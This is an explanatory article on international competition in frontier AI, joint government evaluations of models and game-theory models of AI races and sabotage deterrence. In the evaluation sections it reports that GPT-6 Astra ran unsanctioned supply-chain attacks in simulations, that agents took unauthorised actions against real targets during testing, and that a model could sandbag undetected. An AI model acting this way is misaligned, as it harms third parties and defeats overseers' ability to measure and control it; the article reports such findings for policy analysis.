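# International competition in frontier AI and the joint evaluation of advanced models

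## Frontier models, their evaluation, and two kinds of race

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest any developer has reached. The same model can write software, answer biology questions and, with the right tools, work through long computer tasks without step-by-step direction. States and companies compete to build the most capable models, and some researchers and policy analysts argue that the competitors should also test them together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines "frontier" relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model that qualified in 2024 would not qualify now.

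Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field as of December 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of labs in China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the best known. The Chinese models trail by months. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's testing body, found that two of them performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run the models.

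### What a test can measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Two government bodies do much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for the US government. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, and the institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years.

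In July 2026 the two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main exercise used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. This range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold inside the network, a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one attempt. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

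The testers also gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far it got in turning each one into a working attack. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

All these figures concern what the model *can do*. The range had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders had planted. One success in ten therefore supports only the claim that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has told it to and given it access. The failures prove less than the success does, because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make (prompts, tools, extra training, computing time) to bring out its full ability. Here, Moonshot's hosting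 arrangements had limited the testers to a selection of their tests.

A model's ability is separate from whether its safeguards hold, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards beforehand to measure the most that the models could do. The gap between 17 steps and 28.5 is therefore a gap in ability. It does not show which product would help a criminal with an account more, since the public versions of the American models run with their safeguards on.

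The Kimi K3 test also could not show what the model tends to do unasked, because the testers had told it to attack. Testing for that requires a situation in which the model has a legitimate task and an opportunity to overstep. UK AISI built such situations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and described them in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated its environment, so no command reached a real computer. The model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). It invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Earlier OpenAI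 models did such things less often.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the limits of its authority. Across more than 54,000 simulated tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both UK AISI's and OpenAI's findings may well be right, because UK AISI observed the model in hacking exercises and OpenAI observed it in everyday programming, and a tendency can weaken in one setting while growing in another. A foreign government therefore learns little from the claim that a model is "better aligned" unless it knows which situations the developer tested.

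The same overview also reports that Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to, a behaviour known as sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that it provoked this behaviour deliberately, but the result gives capability testers one more reason to trust a high score more than a low one.

### Why governments want the answers

Cyberattack has more test evidence than any other danger. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, as UK AISI described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find a way in that its builders had not intended. Both did so in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as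 Constantin reported. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same capabilities, but someone who stole the model or a government with privileged access to it might. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

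Governments worry about biological weapons for a different reason. A model that can help design a medicine may also help design a pathogen, which can spread without a network connection. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, summarised Daniel Castro's argument that biological threat design and automated cyberattack are among the failures that neither the United States nor China can manage alone. Restricting access to dangerous tools may not be enough. In October 2026 UK AISI published work on whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information, because an agent that could do so would weaken controls on who gets the originals.

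Loss of human control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop. A modest version has already happened, during what UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls a routine cyber evaluation. With access to the open internet and some safety filters off, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditions were deliberately permissive, and the episode falls far short of a model escaping. But it does show how little borders matter here, since a British agency was running models built by American companies, and the agents could reach targets anywhere on the internet.

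A model released in one country can also cause harm in others. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, and TechInformed noted that third parties can now run the model on their own infrastructure. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A country with strict rules for its own developers is therefore still exposed to models published elsewhere.

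Governments have accepted this in principle for some time. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) starts from that statement. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy saw the major powers beginning to agree about catastrophic risks while they quarrelled over chips, supply chains and standards.

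### Racing for power and racing for safety

A race to power is a competition to build the most capable AI first, for the economic, military or political advantage it brings. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks the two countries are in such a race and that it is speeding up. Each side can justify its speed by pointing to the other's. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument for the American side in September 2026, in remarks that the Center for American Progress quotes: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

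People use "race to safety" loosely, in two senses. In one, rivals compete to have the safest models and to prove it, perhaps because customers, allies or regulators reward them. In the other, safety researchers race against the technology, trying to learn how to test and control models before the models become too capable to handle. Sheehan describes leading scientists in both countries as running this second race, often against the systems they are building.

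The difference affects what anyone should share. A company that competes on safety has some reason to keep a good method to itself, because the method is part of its advantage. If safety research is racing to keep up with capability, a rival's progress on safety is welcome and secrecy wastes time. Sheehan takes the second view. He imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and concludes that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He admits that safety work and capability work are sometimes hard to separate, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it.

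Evaluations serve both kinds of race, which is one reason rivals find them awkward to share. The Kimi K3 assessment warned that a model anyone would soon be able to download could attack weakly defended networks. It also compared the most capable Chinese and American models over time. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported that the model was the most capable from China at its release but lagged behind the leading American models. A Chinese official could fairly read such reports as intelligence on a competitor. But Sheehan argues that if neither government knows anything about the other's testing, each will assume that the other has given up on safety in order to win.

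### Four steps of joint evaluation

Joint evaluation is any arrangement in which two or more countries or developers share the design, running or results of model tests. The possible arrangements can be ranked by how much participants must give away.

| Step | What the participants do | What each one gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Compare test designs, settings and ways of scoring | Know-how about testing |
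| Parallel testing | Test their own models at home by an agreed method, and share some or all of the results | Findings about their own models |
| Mutual testing | Test each other's models | Access to their models |
| Common testing body | Hand the models of all participants to one shared organisation | Control over the testing |

Sheehan's proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", belongs mostly on the lowest step despite its name. He wants the two governments to exchange approaches to testing and learn about each other's safety practices. He does not ask them to adopt a common method or report their scores.

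Allies have cooperated more closely. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, UK AISI records, they had jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models were American, so Britain could examine another country's products without exposing any of its own. Britain and the United States also tested Kimi K3 jointly, but that test was one-sided with respect to China. Mutual testing would require an agreement under which Chinese testers also examined American models.

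Rivals have cooperated in a comparable way on more dangerous technology. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* credits that work with helping arms control agreements. For AI, the most extensive form of joint testing has only been proposed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together, which could house a common testing body. An essay in Lawfare goes further, proposing that the United States and China build their best models in a joint laboratory.

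It is less obvious who would represent China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the nearest counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, as of June 2025, it mainly spoke for China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Chinese regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, run a mandatory registration and testing system that began as a way to control online information. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both China and the United States, the people who know how to test models often lack political authority, while the officials who have that authority lack the technical skill.

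Suppose the two governments agreed to test how well one model from each country could carry out a simulated network attack. They would need a version of the test that measured the danger without teaching either side how to hack better. They would also have to choose the staff and the computers, and give both models the same tools and budget so that the scores were comparable. An American company that keeps its weights secret would risk more than a Chinese company that publishes them. Each side would also want proof that the other had brought its best model, since, as the Lawfare essay points out, a country could develop a better one in secret and share an inferior version. Finally, someone with the power to act on the result would have to say beforehand what a bad result would lead to.

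## When speed pays and when caution pays

Two states can both fear an AI disaster and still rush towards one, because the best choice for each depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when this happens. The following game illustrates this with numbers that do not estimate any real risk.

Two equally matched states are each building a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be cautious or fast. The risk of a disaster that ruins both is 5% if both are cautious, 20% if one is fast and 25% if both are. States that move at the same pace each win half the time, while a fast state wins 80% of the time against a cautious one. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by the rival is worth L, a number between 0 and 1. A state that expects the winner to dominate it has a low L, and a state that expects to share in the benefits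 has a high one. Each state's expected payoff is then:

payoff = (1 − disaster risk) × [chance of winning + (chance of losing × L)]

Suppose L is 0.3. If both states are cautious, each gets 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.62. A state that goes fast against a cautious rival gets 0.80 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.69, and its rival gets 0.35. If both go fast, each gets 0.49.

| L | Both cautious | Fast against cautious | Cautious against fast | Both fast | Kind of game |
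|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | Stag hunt |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 | Caution is always best |

At L = 0.3, a state does better by going fast, whether its rival is cautious (0.69 versus 0.62) or fast (0.49 versus 0.35). Both states therefore go fast and get 0.49, although each would get 0.62 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious does not solve it, since each state would gain by breaking the promise.

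At L = 0.65, a state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or fast. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each state should be cautious if it is more than about 52% sure that the other will be. At L = 0.9, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these risks, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at an L of about 0.52, and stops being a stag hunt at about 0.81.

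### What shared test results could change

Joint evaluation could change what the two states believe about the risks. If L is again 0.3 and joint tests convince both states that the risk is 35% when one goes fast and 40% when both do, going fast alone yields 0.56, less than the 0.62 from mutual caution. The payoffs also fall to 0.29 for a cautious state with a fast rival and to 0.39 for each state when both go fast. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other. Each should therefore hold back if it is at least 64% sure that the other will.

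Both states have to learn the result. If only one sees it, the other still believes the old figures and goes fast regardless. The better-informed state can predict this, so it goes fast too, because 0.39 is better than 0.29. A government that discovers a serious danger in frontier models therefore has a selfish reason to tell its rival, as long as the rival will believe it.

Reassuring test results have the opposite effect. Say L = 0.65 and tests show that speed is less dangerous than either state had feared, with a risk of 10% if one state goes fast and 12% if both do. The payoff from going fast alone then rises to 0.84, compared with 0.78 for mutual caution, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

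Tests can also reveal how strong the rival is. A state with L = 0.3 that expects to win 90% of the time at equal pace gets 0.88 from mutual caution. Going fast against a cautious rival would give it at most 0.80, even if speed made victory certain. If a joint test then shows that the rival is level, the state is again tempted to speed up. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 contained information about both danger and relative strength.

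### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied how information affects a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so 1 − *e* corresponds to L. When µ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by choosing a lower safety level.

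They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. For two teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, the probability of disaster under their formulas is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability has an even chance of winning and sees too little benefit in reducing its precautions. A team that knows it is weak reduces them to compensate. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so it takes fewer when its rival is close behind.

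The order changes when *e* and µ are both 0.5. The same formulas then give 50% with no information, 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Having no information is still safest, and Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this case described AI research well, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. But developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

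Their warning also applies only to information about capability. In the model, the teams learn about one another's capability, while everyone already knows how much danger comes from skimping on safety. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about sharing scores that rank competitors, but not to hide evidence that a system is dangerous.

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

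e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where this e is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because small sacrifices of safety then buy a lot. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches 6 and more dangerous beyond that.

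The article illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so reliable information might have prevented much of the rush. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, revealed a close rival and started the space race. These cases cannot test the model, because the article gives only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

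Nobody can measure *m* directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident people are that progress will be quick. Scientists were still publishing their results when estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent more and hid its work. By this measure, frontier AI has probably become more decisive since 2023, when the article reported that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That would make it riskier to publish a ranking that shows two countries' models are close.

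They also considered races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too, as when both countries release powerful models. Each state then gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own precautions, so both take fewer.

### How people play

Models of this kind assume that players respond sensibly to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

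The data did not support the two researchers' preregistered predictions. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. A separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

Their opponents' choices mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, when a race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would respond with Unsafe by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the result was narrowly significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers chose the analyses behind both findings after seeing that their predictions had failed.

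The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a higher published risk estimate would be enough to slow a race. However, it is a limited guide to how states would behave, because each player's recklessness endangered only that player. In the worked game, a disaster ruins both sides, so each has a reason to care about the other's risk as well as its own.

### Rivals of unequal strength

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. Catastrophe can also be much worse than losing to a rival, whereas in Armstrong's model it can be at most equally bad.

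Three of their four possible outcomes match the worked game: both race, both pause, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A test that frightens only the leader could produce this outcome. But the model probably makes pausing look better than it is, because it treats a pause as completely safe.

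*Safety Not Guaranteed* is more hopeful about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A capable and bitterly hostile one may take the risk sooner. The paper also warns that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, an effect called risk compensation, which cancels part of the safety gain. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is within certain ranges.

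### Whether a decisive lead is worth the risk

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. People who favour a race believe that AGI is coming soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, and that rivals are already trying to build it. They argue that a country that comes second to an authoritarian rival could lose its freedom. In the worked game, this means L is close to zero.

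Those who favor speed also argue that it could help safety. Researchers may need the most capable models, both to study how to control them and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. A lead could also leave time for precautions. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this last point, because a leader who is far ahead can be careful. But two rivals cannot both be far ahead, and if their efforts keep them level, the race is at its most dangerous.

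In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this advantage would make a race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give an advantage too sudden for others to match, and people would find it hardest to control at that speed. Whoever held the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

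Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it is even 12% sure that its rival will, so Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect. But the conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the stag hunt at L = 0.65, the same decision required 52% confidence.

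The best reply to them starts from an example in their own paper. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers China building it just as bad as losing control, so building looks safer. An agreement could change the answer by making China less likely to build, but it would have to bring the chance below 10%. The United States would need to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint, a far stricter requirement than 12%.

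Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring complete domination, and they point out that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. The second point is stronger because it holds even if they are wrong about domination. It has less force for a government that is sure its rival will race regardless. Such a government should race in the stag hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma.

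### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage to restrain an AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could mean secretly corrupting a training run or physically damaging a data centre.

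In the worked game at L = 0.3, a state gains 0.07 by going fast against a cautious rival. A threat that carried an expected penalty between 0.07 and about 0.14 for going fast would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which each state still needs some confidence that the other will be cautious. Above about 0.14, caution would be the better choice even against a fast rival, so neither state would need to trust the other.

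Critics doubt that states could make such a threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot reliably see how advanced each other's projects are. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, whereas AI development has no equally obvious moment for retaliation. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan needs a level of capability that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by an analyst at the think tank RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

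In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would therefore probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the sensible course is to make those threats stabilising. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states would never try, but it is a weaker argument that the threats would restrain anyone. A state that doubted its threat had worked might attack. Katzke and Futerman count the same impulse to strike first among the main dangers of a race.

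Joint evaluation would still be needed under deterrence. Shared tests could provide the common red line that Wildeford finds missing, for example by defining a capability level that neither side may pass without notice. But the results could also show a nervous government which project to attack and when.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to rely instead on resilience, by making its AI industry hard to disrupt. They draw on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive coming second has a higher L, and raising L from 0.3 to 0.65 turns the worked game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

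### Races without a finish line, and states that are not one player

The game in the worked example ends when somebody wins. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models a race with a finish line, but sets the line a fixed number of development rounds away and treats near and distant finishes separately. Real competition may have no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody speaks of a race for GDP, because no level of GDP counts as winning, and they think an AI race makes sense only if some level of AI brings domination. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a contest with several events, in which a country's result depends on its benefits minus its losses from accidents and misuse.

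Caution can make sense even in a race with no finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap and continues during a pause until safety catches up. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. Faster safety research makes keeping pace easier to sustain, so it can slow the race to power. Hidden internal models make keeping pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

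*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may continue until disaster is certain, even though they would have stopped if they had seen each other clearly. When trust is moderate, a shorter delay can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop early. Still faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse.

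Both papers are about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. It then matters whether the players are governments or companies. The American government may not mind which American company leads, but each company minds very much. In the worked game, the government could have an L of 0.9 for a domestic race in which each company has an L of 0.3. The companies would then hurry even without a foreign rival.

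The race has more than two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Few of those programmes could compete at the frontier today, but an agreement between two governments would leave out anyone able to catch up later.

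*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders who serve the same state also judge uncertainty differently. Scientists may conclude from a test result that the risk is 35%, while a minister hears this as one opinion among several, alongside an intelligence estimate that the rival is six months behind. The minister would then use the old figures to decide how fast to proceed, regardless of what the two countries' testers had agreed.

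## Whether the United States and China are racing, and for what

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about American policy. According to this argument, the United States must slow AI development before it builds something that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. The claim that China will not slow down is a factual one about a foreign country, and Thompson has met many people around the industry who use it to defend American strategy while admitting that they are no experts on China. If the claim is false, believing it could start a race that neither side wanted.

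Anyone can check the belief against what the two governments say they want, what each side builds, and how far apart the models are.

### What the two governments say they want

The United States openly describes itself as being in a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the heading "Winning the Race", and its opening quotation from President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, states that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. An executive order issued the same month promotes the export of American AI technology. By the administration's own account, then, a large part of winning is getting other countries to build on American products, which is a contest for customers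 that neither side can win permanently.

In 2026 Trump spoke more as if the race had a finish line. In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A day later Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation without naming any, and thought that winning would help with the risks. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he again gave no details.

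The Chinese government's main AI policy, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus, measures success by how widely AI is used. The government wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The South China Morning Post observed that the directive stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence, but saw its emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate applications. The text supports this reading, since it also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model architectures.

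In its diplomacy, China talks about sharing AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" and proposes a system for testing and evaluating its risks. It also mentions platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, which would let one country accept another's tests. This mention comes in an article on helping developing countries, between joint laboratories and training programmes, so it may not refer to joint evaluation of frontier models, although it sounds similar. A further plan, from July 2026, includes measures on data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

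Within China, the tone is more competitive. In *Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI*, published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Yu Xiaohui (2026) writes that promoting AI throughout the economy is imperative for "winning strategic initiative". Yu, who heads CAICT, a Chinese research institute that advises on technology policy, also repeats the Party's call to seize the "commanding heights" of AI. He uses the language of a race, but by "commanding heights" he means leadership in industrial applications.

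### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 the same journal published a much darker essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in Qiushi's *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who proposed "AI safety in parallel", calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it.

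The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, but blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and complains that falling trust between the great powers has held up cooperation on several matters, including joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Joint tests of frontier models would mean starting with a more sensitive subject.

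Two months earlier, Beijing had sounded quite different. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering". China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own list of six AI risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) concluded that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart.

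But as Thorbecke points out, a Chinese policy document from that same September, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, explicitly added loss of control to its list of risks, so the concern in the *Qiushi* essay also appeared in official policy. Chinese officials seem able to worry about losing control of AI and still refuse to slow its development, as Beijing did when Americans suggested it, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). The third step of Thompson's argument therefore describes China's public position correctly, but it does not show that China would refuse a verified bargain, since no one had offered it one.

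### What each side builds

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. He thinks the leading American companies face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, and when he wrote in September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Spending driven by rivalry among American companies is poor evidence of a race with China.

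American companies are usually said to pursue the most capable models while China spreads cheap ones. ABC News, for example, contrasts America's cutting-edge chips and fast-growing stock of data centres with the worldwide adoption of affordable open models from China. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that, among Chinese models, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 743 billion. All three companies publish the weights, and their models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models.

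China's preference for efficient models and wide use is weaker evidence about its aims than it seems. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and a country short of chips would have good reason to make these choices even if it badly wanted to reach superintelligence first. The test would be what Chinese companies did with more computing power. A model of 2.8 trillion parameters looks like an attempt to reach the frontier as well as to sell something cheap.

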